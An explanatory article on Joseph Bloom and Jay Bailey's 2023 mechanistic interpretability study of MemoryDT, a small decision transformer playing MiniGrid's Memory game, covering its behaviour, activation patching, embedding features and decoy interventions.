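# Bloom and Bailey's interpretability study of MemoryDT, a gridworld decision transformer

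## The task, the model and how it behaves

MemoryDT is a small neural network that plays a simple memory game on a grid. In 2023 Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, tried to work out how it chooses its moves, and Jay Bailey, a software engineer, joined him partway through. The study is an example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by identifying the computations inside it.

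The results appear in two posts from 2023. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, May 2023) describes how MemoryDT behaves when a person plays along with it and gives some early measurements of its internals. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, October 2023) identifies a direction in the model's input vectors that represents the goal of the current game, and shows that changing it reversed the model's choices. Both posts anticipate a full account of the model's inner workings, but Bloom's later progress report on Manifund, a funding platform, does not include one among its results. By then he had switched to language models.

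The study grew out of Bloom's final project for ARENA, a training programme for engineers moving into AI alignment. Paul Colognese suggested decision transformers as the subject. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) describes how Bloom analysed a one-layer model that steers around moving obstacles and traced some of its behaviour to individual components. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and other long-range dangers, gave him $50,000 for six months of further research. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, wrote in the fund's payout report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), that interpretability work on this kind of model was neglected and very relevant to safety, and that the approach would need a better understanding of the circuits that do the optimising.

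Bailey joined the project days before the first post went up, and Bloom wrote that post in the first person. Bailey had earlier been a scholar under Owain Evans at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey credits Bloom with nearly all the analysis in the second post. Bailey did engineering tasks and made or improved many of the figures.

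### Transformers that imitate agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, sometimes receives a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on recordings of other agents and never acts during training.

A decision transformer is trained offline on recorded episodes, each a complete run of the game. Each step of an episode supplies a reward-to-go (RTG), an observation and an action, and the network learns to predict the next action from everything that came before it. The RTG is the reward earned over the rest of the episode, which is known for a recording. When the trained model plays a new game, the outcome isn't known yet, so the user chooses the RTG. For MemoryDT, the user sets it to about 0.9 to request success and 0 to request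 failure. When a reader asked why the RTG should count as more than another piece of input, Bloom answered that it is just another piece of input, except that it predicts the actions unusually well because it comes from the episode's outcome.

A transformer first turns each item of input (a token) into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. One calculation in each head determines which earlier tokens to read, and another determines what to write as a result. MLPs process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest observation into a score, or logit, for each possible action, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

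People who study these networks look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the instruction is a key", which a model may represent as a direction in its vector space. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Bloom calls a model like MemoryDT an agent simulator. The recordings it learns from come from agents of varying quality, and a good imitator has to reproduce the bad ones too, much as a language model can continue a text in the style of a careful or careless writer. He says the same of Gato, which DeepMind presented as a "generalist agent" but which, in his view, only simulates agents.

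Bloom thought such a model could stand in for a language model because both are transformers, learn by predicting the next token in recorded data, can be trained further afterwards, and need steering before they are of much use. The small model also has a task with a built-in standard of success. Bloom compares getting a key to unlock a door with getting ChatGPT to start a crypto business. Both require many separate predictions to add up to a consistent course of action, but a researcher has some hope of following how that happens in the key task.

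MemoryDT may not resemble language models closely enough for findings about it to transfer. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the second post, was unsure that such a small model could teach anyone much about alignment. Bloom replied that this depends on whether small and large models follow the same rules, and pointed to MemoryDT's size (over a million parameters) and its similarity to language models in architecture and training. Those are reasons to expect some findings to transfer, but they don't show which ones will. In the first post, Bloom had acknowledged that he could be wrong about such models being useful, and called their usefulness a hypothesis worth testing.

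### The Memory task

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid games for reinforcement learning research. According to Farama's *Memory*, the official description of MiniGrid's Memory game, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object. It then walks down a narrow corridor to a fork with an object at each end, and has to go to the one that matches the object in the room. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for success and 0 for failure. Bloom and Bailey give 0.892 as the highest reward an optimal player can get, which is what the formula yields for six steps out of a limit of fifty.

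The object in the room is the instruction, and the two at the fork are the targets. Games differ only in whether the instruction is a key or a ball and in which target is on which side. Let A be 1 when the instruction is a key, and let B be 1 when the ball is on the left.

| Instruction | Left target | Right target | A | B | A XOR B | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | Left |
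| Key | Ball | Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | 0 | 1 | 1 | Left |
| Ball | Key | Ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |

XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the correct policy is to turn left if A XOR B is 1 and right otherwise. Bloom and Bailey liked the task because changing either fact always changes the correct turn, so whatever the model has encoded about the instruction or the targets should show up in its behavior.

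From the starting square, the agent can see the instruction and both targets, so the first observation determines which way it should turn. But no linear function of that observation can compute the correct turn. Suppose a score s = c + aA + bB, where a positive value means left. The two left-turn rows of the table require c + a > 0 and c + b > 0, which together give 2c + a + b > 0. The two right-turn rows require c < 0 and c + a + b < 0, which together give 2c + a + b < 0. No values of a, b and c satisfy both. A model that solves the task therefore has to combine A and B nonlinearly, in the layers above its input vectors.

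The model also has to remember the instruction, which appears only in the first observation. The best path is four steps forward, a turn, and one more step forward, and the targets stay in sight for most of it.

### Training data and architecture

To get episodes for MemoryDT to imitate, Bloom first trained a recurrent agent from BabyAI, an earlier research project, until it reliably solved the task. He then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play, a third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature controls how random the choice of action is. It divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities, so at temperature T an action with logit z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). An action whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. The high-temperature agent makes mistakes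 and wanders, but it sometimes recovers, and Bloom wanted those recoveries in the data.

MiniGrid offers seven actions, but only left, right and forward help in this game; the others include picking up, dropping and "done". The algorithm that trained the BabyAI agent gave a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and the agent had learned to earn it by taking pointless actions that barely reduced its reward. At temperature 5 it took many of these actions, which ended up in the recordings.

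MemoryDT has three layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and eight 32-dimensional attention heads per layer. Its input is 26 tokens covering nine timesteps, with three tokens per timestep except the last, which omits the action the model has to predict. When the game has run for fewer than nine steps, padding fills the early slots. An agent that walks straight to the fork gets there on its fifth observation, so the first observation, which contains the instruction, is in slot 5 and the current one is in slot 9. To choose the correct turn, the model has to move information from slot 5 to slot 9.

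Bloom chose the format of the observations carefully. MiniGrid describes each square with three whole numbers, for object, colour and state, and in his earlier obstacle project he had fed these numbers directly to the model. Obstacles were coded as 6 and the goal as 8, so the input value for an obstacle was three quarters of the value for the goal. Early versions of that model dodged obstacles but then steered away from the goal as well.

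For MemoryDT he switched to yes-or-no facts. The agent sees a field of 7 by 7 squares, and each square has 20 channels, one for every possible object, colour and state. That makes 980 elementary facts, such as "key at position (2,6)" or "green at position (2,6)". Bloom and Bailey call them vocabulary items. Each has its own learned vector of length 256, and the vector for a whole observation is the sum of the vectors for the items present:

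O = Σ I(i, j, c) · f(i, j, c)

Here i and j give the position, c is the channel, f is the learned vector, and I is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is absent. The agent always occupies position (3,6), at the bottom centre of its own view. At the start, the instruction is at (2,6), immediately to the agent's left, and the targets are at (1,2) and (5,2). When the agent reaches the fork, the targets appear at (1,6) and (5,6).

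This scheme gives the model no knowledge of space or objects. Before training, "key at (2,6)" is no more related to "key at (2,5)" than to "green at (0,0)". The vocabulary also has no item for "the instruction is a key". If MemoryDT has any such concept, it must have learned to construct it from the items during training, and the second post is largely a search for it.

The model embeds the RTG much more simply, by multiplying one learned vector by the number the user supplies. Because the game's only reward comes at the end, this number is the same at every timestep. Bloom found this repetition inconvenient for analysis and gave it as one reason to consider other kinds of model.

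### Playing the model by hand

Before looking inside MemoryDT, Bloom spent a good deal of time playing with it in an app he had built. The app displays the model's probabilities for each action while a person moves the agent with the keyboard. The person can override the model and see what it would do next. There are only four layouts, and the model nearly always takes the same path through each, so it would never reach most of the interesting situations on its own.

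Without intervention, MemoryDT follows a set routine. At an RTG of about 0.9, it walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the object that matches the instruction and steps forward, with very high confidence in nearly every action. At an RTG of 0, it turns the other way at the end of the corridor and goes to the wrong object.

The only real decision in the routine is whether to turn left or right at the end of the corridor. Once the agent has turned, the model moves it forward, even if the player has just turned the agent in the direction the model had ranked lower. Bloom calls this a "cached decision", but the model could play this way without storing a choice. It could have learned only that, in the recordings, a turn at the fork is usually followed by a step forward.

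An RTG of 0 does more than reverse the turn. The model spreads its probabilities more widely, above all when the player has pushed it off the routine, and some of the probability goes to pointless actions such as "drop" and "done". At 0.9 that never happens. Bloom's explanation is that the RTG leaks information about which agent the model should be imitating. The leak is easy to put in numbers. If the low-temperature agent fails in a fraction f₁ of its episodes and the high-temperature agent in a fraction f₅, then the share of failed episodes that come from the high-temperature agent is

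(2/3)f₅ / [(2/3)f₅ + (1/3)f₁]

The agent solved the task reliably before Bloom began recording, so f₁ should be small and the share close to 1. Asking the model to fail is therefore almost the same as asking it to imitate the erratic agent. Asking it to succeed is weaker evidence of which agent to imitate, since the erratic agent sometimes succeeds too. Bloom thought that pushing the model off its usual path had a similar effect to asking for failure, because the steadier agent seldom left that path.

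Many of the recorded episodes with no reward ended at the wrong object, so the wrong turn is the better prediction when the RTG is 0. MemoryDT can therefore take the wrong turn this consistently without having a goal of losing.

The RTG gives poor control over the model's behavior between the two extremes. Under the reward formula, an RTG of 0.5 corresponds to succeeding after about 56% of the permitted steps, so the model would have to take longer than it needs, which it hasn't learned to do. Bloom found that it reproduces successes and failures but not the relation between the RTG and the time taken. His obstacle model had much the same weakness. When he plotted the reward it obtained against the reward he had requested, the curve was S-shaped, whereas a well-calibrated model would give a straight line. Bloom and Bailey later mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect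 discrete ranges of RTG, so it may represent more information about the RTG than its behavior shows.

The model's play can establish which inputs affect its choice, and at which point in the game, but not how the network gets from those inputs to the choice. Four layouts and two RTG settings make eight situations, and a network that had memorised eight answers would play exactly like one that represented the instruction and the targets separately and then combined them. Bloom described the first post as mostly "model psychology", with no well-understood circuits yet.

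The agent departs from this routine in one layout, where the instruction is a key, the key is on the left, the ball is on the right, and the RTG is about 0.9. At the fork, the model ranks no action clearly above the others. If the player always chooses the top-ranked action, the agent turns right twice, which leaves it facing back down the corridor with the instruction in view again. It then turns right a third time and walks to the key. This "look-back" takes two more steps than a single left turn, but the agent still succeeds.

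Lost information can't be the whole explanation, because the first observation is still in slot 5 when the agent reaches the fork. At an RTG of 0 in the same layout, the model turns right, towards the ball, 88% of the time. Bloom took this as a sign that the model does in some sense "know" which turn loses. The 88% is limited evidence for this, because right is also the top-ranked action at 0.9, and a general lean to the right in this layout would raise the figure too. The layout with the same targets but a ball as the instruction supports him better. There the wrong turn is left, and the model takes it if Bloom's general description of play at an RTG of 0 holds. In that case, the instruction does affect the turn at an RTG of 0, and the hesitation at 0.9 must come from something that happens to the instruction later in the network. Bloom called the mismatch an "apparent contradiction" and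 hoped to explain it by tracing the components involved.

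## The search for circuits

Bloom had not worked out any circuit in MemoryDT when he published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* in May 2023. He instead described some "curiosities" about the model's internals and apologised for having rushed that part. He had got further with the smaller model from his ARENA project, in which he connected one behaviour to particular weights.

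### An obstacle-avoidance circuit in one layer

The smaller model plays Dynamic Obstacles, a MiniGrid game in which the agent has to reach a green goal square while obstacles move at random. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, and walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. At an RTG of about 0.9, the model avoids obstacles and heads for the goal. At 0, it avoids both the obstacles and the goal, and at −1, it avoids the goal but not the obstacles.

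Bloom trained versions with zero, one and two layers and chose a one-layer version with two attention heads and an MLP. Its input is two tokens, the RTG and the current observation, and it predicts the action from the observation's final vector. The RTG can therefore affect the action only through the two heads.

Bloom also left out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vectors inside most transformers. Without it, the model's preference between two actions is a plain sum. Let x be the observation's embedding, h₀ and h₁ the outputs of the two heads, m the output of the MLP, and u the output vector for each action. Then, apart from any constant,

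score for forward − score for right = (u_forward − u_right) · (x + h₀ + h₁ + m)

and each component's share can be read off separately. The difference between two scores is more informative than either score alone, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To find out which components mattered, Bloom replaced the output of each one with its average value, a procedure called mean ablation. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* gives one example for each component:

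| Component ablated | RTG | Situation | Probability of forward before | Probability of forward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Facing the goal from above | About 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Facing an obstacle | About 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | Facing the goal from the left | About 0 | 0.88 |

Replacing the outputs with zeros gave similar results. Avoiding the goal depended on head 0 when the agent came from above and on the MLP when it came from the left, even though it looks like a single behaviour from outside. One commenter was surprised that the behaviours were so localised. Bloom had not expected it either, and saw no strong reason to think that larger models would be the same.

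Head 1 has the fullest explanation of any component in the study. Its query-key (QK) weights determine which token it attends to, and its output-value (OV) weights determine what it outputs. For the square directly in front of the agent, the QK weights on attention to the RTG token are −0.244 for the object code and −0.217 for the colour code, so anything other than an empty square shifts attention from the RTG to the observation. The OV weights for the same square are −0.864 for the object code and 0.168 for the colour code, so when the head attends to an observation with an obstacle in front, it lowers the score for "forward". The MLP then tends to amplify the head's output.

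Bloom reasoned that attending less to the RTG token may itself discourage moving forward, because the token's embedding has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right direction. This figure is only a rough guide, since an attention head transforms whatever it copies.

The circuit may stop working at an RTG of −1 because the negative number flips the RTG's vector. That should reverse the effect of the QK weights, so that an obstacle makes the head attend more to the RTG token and less to the observation.

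The circuit was also affected by the fault in this model's input, which represented MiniGrid's object and colour codes as plain numbers. In the table below, the embedding column gives Bloom's own calculation for the square in front of the agent, 0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code. The last column is calculated in the same way from his OV weights for head 1, assuming that the head reads only the observation.

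| Square in front | Object code | Colour code | Embedding's effect on forward minus right | Head 1's effect on forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.86 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 | −4.85 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 | −6.74 |

The embedding alone accounts for most of the agent's avoidance of walls, mainly because walls happen to have a high colour code. It hardly discourages the agent from walking into an obstacle, so head 1 has to do that. But head 1 discourages entering the goal even more strongly, because the goal's object code is 8 and an obstacle's is 6. This fits the early versions' avoidance of the goal, which Bloom fixed by training more often on the last step of each episode.

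The head 1 circuit doesn't explain how the finished model enters the goal at a high RTG. Bloom associated goal-seeking with the observation's embedding, but the embedding's 1.42 is small compared with head 1's −6.74. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since one measures forward against right and the other measures forward alone. Even so, other squares or components probably have to supply the rest.

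Bloom called all of this a proof of concept and practice, not rigorous evidence. He had used linear methods on selected examples, so he could have missed counterexamples. He also warned that success on such a simple model was only weak evidence that the approach would work on more complicated ones. He later repeated the analysis with a better encoding and found mostly similar results that were slightly easier to interpret.

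### Attention and output weights in MemoryDT

MemoryDT lacks most of what made the smaller model easy to interpret. It has 24 heads instead of two and 26 tokens instead of two, and components in its later layers respond to the output of earlier layers. It also uses layer normalisation, which Bloom said he wished he didn't need, so the effect of each component on the scores depends on the size of everything else in the vector.

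Bloom started with the attention pattern of head 0 in layer 0, the first of the three layers. At an RTG of 0.90, the observation and action tokens attend to the first observation, in slot 5, but the RTG tokens do not. The action tokens also seem to attend to earlier actions, and he suspected that this helped the model memorise episodes or identify which agent it was imitating.

At an RTG of 0, the observation tokens still attend to slot 5, but the later action and RTG tokens now attend to the RTG token in slot 7. Setting the RTG to 0 should cause some change, because it multiplies the learned RTG vector by zero at every timestep. The preference for slot 7 is harder to explain. In the first layer, the RTG tokens can differ only in their position information, so the one in slot 7 holds no information about the requested reward that the others lack. Bloom had theories about this and promised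 to share them in the next post, but Bloom and Bailey postponed the discussion of RTG again.

The observation tokens' attention is the more useful finding, because it means head 0 could carry the instruction from slot 5 to slot 9 in a single step. An attention pattern doesn't establish that it does, since it shows where a head reads from but not what the head copies or whether later components use the copied information.

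Bloom also looked at the output end of the network using congruence, a measure from Joseph Miller and Clement Neo's *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. Congruence is the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's output vector, and it measures how much the neuron raises that token's score when it is active. Miller and Neo had found a single MLP neuron in the language model GPT-2 Large that was crucial for predicting the word "an" and whose output weights matched the model's output vector for that word.

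In MemoryDT the tokens of interest are actions. Bloom found that later layers had more neurons congruent with left, right and forward, and that the matches there were stronger. We would expect this if earlier layers represent the situation and later layers convert that representation into a choice of action. But congruence depends only on weights, so it can't show when a neuron activates, and a neuron with large output weights may rarely activate.

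Later components can also cancel what a neuron writes. Janiak and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently removed the output of earlier heads. They showed that this removal can make a standard measure of each component's direct effect on the scores misleading. The risk is greatest for neurons in MemoryDT's first two layers, because they have components after them.

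### Patching the instruction

Activation patching tests a component by changing it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then repeats one of the runs with a single activation copied in from the other. Bloom called the original input "clean" and the altered one "corrupt", and measured how far a clean activation brought the corrupt run back:

restored logit difference = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

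Each term on the right is a logit difference, the score for left minus the score for right. The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it closes the whole gap. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching results are sensitive to the details of the method. They recommended measuring the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

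Bloom used the look-back layout, in which the instruction is a key and the key is on the left. The clean logit difference was −0.066, so the model scored left and right turns almost equally. Changing the instruction to a ball moved the difference to −8.275, a strong preference for right. Patching showed that information about the instruction passed immediately from the first observation to the one in slot 9. This is consistent with the attention pattern in layer 0, although other heads in that layer could also have moved the information.

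The May 2023 post gives the RTG in this experiment as 0. For a companion experiment, which changes the RTG but not the instruction, it gives 0 for the clean run and 0.90 for the corrupt one. These two values appear to be swapped, although Bloom doesn't say so, since they fit the behaviour he reports only if the clean run had an RTG of 0.90.

A logit difference of −0.066 makes a right turn only about 1.07 times as likely as a left turn, so the probability of turning right is at most 52%. Yet Bloom reports that in this layout the model turns right 88% of the time at an RTG of 0 and hesitates at an RTG of about 0.9. The other run in the companion experiment has a logit difference of −5.096, which makes a right turn about 163 times as likely as a left turn. This fits the 88% figure if most of the remaining probability goes to other actions, as it tends to at an RTG of 0.

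The result of changing the instruction supports the same conclusion. When the instruction is a ball, right is the winning turn, so a model asked to succeed should strongly prefer right. Yet Bloom's post describes that preference as a failure. When Bloom and Bailey later tested the same arrangement of targets at an RTG of 0.892, reversing the instruction did not reverse the preferred turn. The values −0.066 and −8.275 fit that result, since both are negative and therefore favour right.

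If the labels are swapped, the experiment shows more about the look-back than Bloom concluded from it. The instruction reaches slot 9 and moves the logit difference by 8.2 at the setting where the model hesitates, so the hesitation can't come from a failure to read the instruction. The two values lie about 4.1 on either side of −4.2. The key may push the model towards left by about 4.1 while something else in this layout pushes it towards right by about as much, so that the two nearly cancel. Two measurements can't establish that the effects simply add, but they are a reason to look for what pushes the model towards right.

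### Patching the reward-to-go

The companion experiment changed the RTG at every timestep, which moved the logit difference from −0.066 to −5.096. Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 1, the middle layer, recovered 0.87 of the gap:

−5.096 + 0.87 × (−0.066 + 5.096) ≈ −0.72

Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 2, the last layer, recovered nothing. Bloom called this "weird" and wondered whether he had made a mistake.

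A mistake is possible, but the two results don't contradict each other. The final vector at slot 9 is the sum

x + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where x is the embedding and a and m are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. The middle MLP's output, m₁, stays in this sum and can affect the scores without passing through the last MLP. Restoring m₂ replaces only the final term and leaves m₁ as it was in the corrupt run. If the last MLP adds roughly the same amount to left minus right at both RTGs, restoring it will do nothing.

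The zero is informative because a component's clean output already reflects the clean versions of everything before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. So if the RTG's effect on the turn had to pass through the last MLP, restoring that MLP's output should have recovered much of the gap. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability methods for non-experts, likewise takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

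"Relevant" here refers only to the choice between left and right. The logit difference doesn't measure the extra probability that pointless actions get at an RTG of 0, so the last MLP could cause that increase and still score zero.

Bloom described "some kind of 'collection'" leading up to the middle MLP, which may simply pass on what earlier components have gathered from the RTG tokens. Its restored share of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that it performs 87% of the computation. Restored shares for different components can overlap, and they needn't add up to 1.

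The RTG tokens are awkward to patch because the same number appears in all nine, including the four that are padding when the agent reaches the fork. If a head spreads its attention across all nine, restoring just one may have little effect even though the model relies on them together.

Restoring one RTG token also creates a sequence whose requested reward differs between timesteps, which never happened in training. Bloom changed all nine tokens together to avoid this, so he couldn't tell which ones the model used. Even then, he worried that his patches put the model in situations unlike those it had learned from. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying reward models, lists the same problem as a general limitation of patching. The instruction is much easier to work with because it appears in only one observation, and changing it produces another ordinary game.

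### The checks Bloom planned

Bloom meant to test his hypotheses with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. In MemoryDT, path patching could separate two explanations of the 0.87. The middle MLP may affect the scores directly, or it may affect them indirectly by changing what the heads in the last layer do. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

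He thought causal scrubbing would be even more rigorous, but expected it to take a lot of work here. It requires a complete hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what each one depends on. The researcher then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference, and checks that the model still behaves the same way. The project's documentation also listed causal scrubbing as future work. In October, Bloom and Bailey still had the circuit analysis and the study of RTG on their to-do list.

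Bloom patched activations only from the clean run into the corrupt one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Testing whether it is necessary means copying corrupt activations into the clean run, which can give a different result. If either of two heads can deliver the instruction, restoring one is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting one may not disrupt it. The patching results therefore don't show whether MemoryDT has one route for the instruction or several.

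These results also come from the one layout where the model departs from its routine, so the same components may not play the same roles in the other three. The task requires the model to combine the instruction nonlinearly with the positions of the targets. Patching located the instruction at slot 9 and much of the RTG's effect in the middle MLP, but it did not identify where or how the network combines either of them with the targets to choose a turn.

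## Features in the observation embeddings and the tests on them

Bloom wrote in his Manifund progress report that attempts to find circuits in MemoryDT before October 2023 had produced several negative results, which he attributed partly to the model spreading its processing over many components. In their October post, Bloom and Bailey instead studied what MemoryDT represents by examining the learned vectors of its vocabulary items. They treated the circuits that use these representations as a black box.

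Bloom and Bailey worked from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in a vector space. If this is true of MemoryDT, some direction should represent "the instruction is a key", even though the vocabulary has no such item. Other researchers had already found a linear representation of the board in a transformer that plays Othello and had successfully intervened on it.

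### Similar and opposite vectors

The vectors for the vocabulary items all started with a length of about 0.32, and some grew longer during training. Many of the longest belonged to keys, balls and the colour green. A long vector for "ball at (2,6)" makes sense, because that is where the instruction appears at the start. The long vector for "ball at (0,6)" is odder, because a ball shouldn't appear there unless the agent has moved it.

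To compare directions, Bloom and Bailey calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of key and ball vectors:

cos(f, g) = (f · g) / (|f| |g|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Bloom and Bailey drew the similarities as a heatmap and used a clustering algorithm to put similar vectors next to each other, a technique they borrowed from systems biology.

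The vectors for a key and a ball at the same position tended to be antipodal, meaning that they pointed in opposite directions. The two objects cannot occupy the same square at the same time. Vectors for items that occur together tended to point the same way. One such pair is "key at (1,2)" and "ball at (5,2)", which make up one arrangement of the targets as the agent sees it from the start.

The embedding sum helps explain the second pattern. Because the model adds the vectors of the items present, the same change to any of them has the same effect on the prediction error, so training pushes them all in the same direction. Two items that nearly always appear together therefore get nearly the same updates.

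Shared updates can't explain why keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) also formed a cluster, because the agent sees the instruction at only one of these positions at a time. Bloom and Bailey suggested that items also become similar when they have the same implications for what the agent should do. A key at any of these positions means that the instruction is a key. They sorted the important items by what the agent is looking at and from where:

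| Object seen | Agent's situation | Positions in the agent's view |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At the start | (2,6) |
| Instruction | Turned early, before the fork | (1,5), (0,5) |
| Instruction | Looking back down the corridor | (4,2), (4,3) |
| Targets | At the start | (1,2), (5,2) |
| Targets | At the fork, facing either way along the corridor | (1,6), (5,6) |

### The instruction and target features

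Bloom and Bailey then used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for a shared direction within each group. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If x₁, x₂, … are the vectors after subtracting their average, the first component is the unit vector v that maximises Σ(v · xᵢ)². Its share of the variance is that sum divided by Σ|xᵢ|².

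Bloom and Bailey learned little from PCA when they first applied it to the embeddings more broadly. Restricting it to one group makes the main direction more likely to match the concept the group shares.

The instruction group contained the keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3). The first two components explained 85.12% of its variance, and Bloom and Bailey attribute 60% to the first alone. The first component, the instruction feature, separates keys from balls at all four positions.

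The antipodal pairs partly explain this separation. If the ball vector is roughly the negative of the key vector at the same position, any direction that gives the key a positive value gives the ball a negative one. The more informative result is that the keys at all four positions have the same sign, so a single direction can represent the instruction wherever the agent sees it. This result also partly reflects the choice of vectors, since Bloom and Bailey picked this group because its members clustered. They still had to test the candidate feature they found with PCA.

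Bloom and Bailey also took the dot product of this direction with every key and ball vector and displayed the values on the 7 by 7 grid in what they call a feature map. The feature was present to varying degrees at many positions where the agent might see the instruction. Keys and balls tended to have values of similar size but opposite sign.

The second component was harder to interpret. It distinguishes the starting position from the look-back position, but in opposite ways for keys and balls. The antipodal pairs also explain that reversal, because no direction can give two opposite vectors the same positive value to mark their position. They don't explain why keys and balls at (3,4) project noticeably onto this component while those at (4,3), right beside the look-back position, barely do. Bloom and Bailey left open whether there was a real second feature. If there was one that wasn't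 perpendicular to the first component, PCA would distort it, because PCA forces its components to be perpendicular.

In the target group, the first two components explained 83.69% of the variance. The first reflects the arrangement of the targets as seen from the start, and the second reflects the arrangement as seen from the fork. The model has one direction for the instruction across several viewpoints, but two nearly perpendicular directions for the arrangement of the targets. Bloom and Bailey saw faint signs of a more general target feature and suspected that longer training might produce it.

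These groups also suggest that, for the targets, the embeddings represent which object is on which side, not just the type of object. A general key-versus-ball direction would give the same sign to a key at (1,2) and a key at (5,2). But "key at (1,2)" resembles "ball at (5,2)", and "ball at (5,2)" is roughly opposite to "key at (5,2)".

Bloom and Bailey describe both groups as examples of superposition, in which several features share dimensions of a vector space. The target vectors come close to isotropic superposition, where features are spread as far apart as possible, with two antipodal pairs at nearly right angles to each other. The instruction vectors look more like anisotropic superposition, where related features cluster, because the keys from different viewpoints are grouped together and so are the balls.

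An antipodal pair counts as superposition if its two ends are treated as separate features. "The instruction is a key" and "the instruction is a ball" could be two features sharing a dimension, or one feature with two values. Exactly one of them is true in every game, so the geometry is consistent with both readings. Bloom favoured the first, and wrote on Manifund that the model had extensive superposition despite having plenty of capacity.

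### Misleading the model with decoys

If MemoryDT identifies the instruction by adding up this feature, decoys should be able to outweigh the real instruction without removing it. Bloom and Bailey tested this by adding the vectors for two decoy objects, without their colours, to the first observation. When the instruction was a key at (2,6), they added balls at (0,5) and (4,2); when it was a ball, they added keys. (One of their lists gives the second position as (2,4), but the instruction group and their results use (4,2).)

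Bloom and Bailey measured the effect after the agent had walked four steps forward and had to choose a turn. They tested the four layouts at RTGs of 0.892 and 0, for eight cases in total. In each case they compared five versions of the first observation: the original, one with the real instruction swapped, one with each decoy alone, and one with both decoys. The original was the negative control, which scores 0 on their scale of restored logit difference, and the swapped instruction was the positive control, which scores 1.

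An example with invented numbers shows why two decoys might work. Suppose the key at (2,6) contributes +1.0 to the instruction feature and a ball there would contribute −1.0. The ball at (0,5) contributes −0.9 and the ball at (4,2) contributes −0.8. Suppose also that the logit difference changes in proportion to the total.

| First observation | Total instruction feature (invented) | Expected restored logit difference |
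|---|---|---|
| Key at (2,6) | +1.0 | 0 |
| Key, plus ball at (0,5) | +0.1 | 0.45 |
| Key, plus ball at (4,2) | +0.2 | 0.40 |
| Key, plus both balls | −0.7 | 0.85 |
| Ball at (2,6) in place of the key | −1.0 | 1 |

Neither ball alone outweighs the key, but the two together change the sign of the total. Their effect is still smaller than that of a real swap, which removes the key and adds a ball.

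Two decoys restored at most 0.92 of the logit difference, and mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. Bloom and Bailey had expected them to work as well as a real swap. When they measured the instruction feature in each observation, the two decoys had shifted it less than the swap had, which may explain the shortfall.

The effects of single decoys were less predictable. In roughly half the cases, each decoy restored about half the logit difference, as a linear response would imply. In some others, a single decoy did almost nothing. In one case, with a ball as the instruction and an RTG of 0, a key at (0,5) produced 0.43 of the effect and a key at (4,2) only 0.03.

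The instruction feature could explain such a gap if the model's response in that layout rises steeply between the totals that the two decoys produce. But the decoys may also differ in some other way that affects the response, perhaps in the second component, which distinguishes the look-back position from the start.

Someone who knew the game could have chosen these decoys without looking inside the model. In the training data, a ball at (0,5) or (4,2) is normally good evidence that the instruction is a ball, so the decoys would give any model that had learned this two pieces of evidence against one. The vectors add a prediction of how the evidence should combine. A stricter test of that prediction would have included decoys that should have little effect because they are at squares where the feature map shows little of the instruction feature.

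### Changing the feature directly

Bloom and Bailey next changed the instruction feature without adding any objects. If O is the embedding of the first observation, v is the instruction direction with length 1, and t is the desired value of the feature, an edit of this kind can be written as

O′ = O + (t − v · O) v

The new embedding has the value t along v and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. Bloom and Bailey varied t and plotted the logit difference against it. The curves resembled those from the decoy experiment but were clearer.

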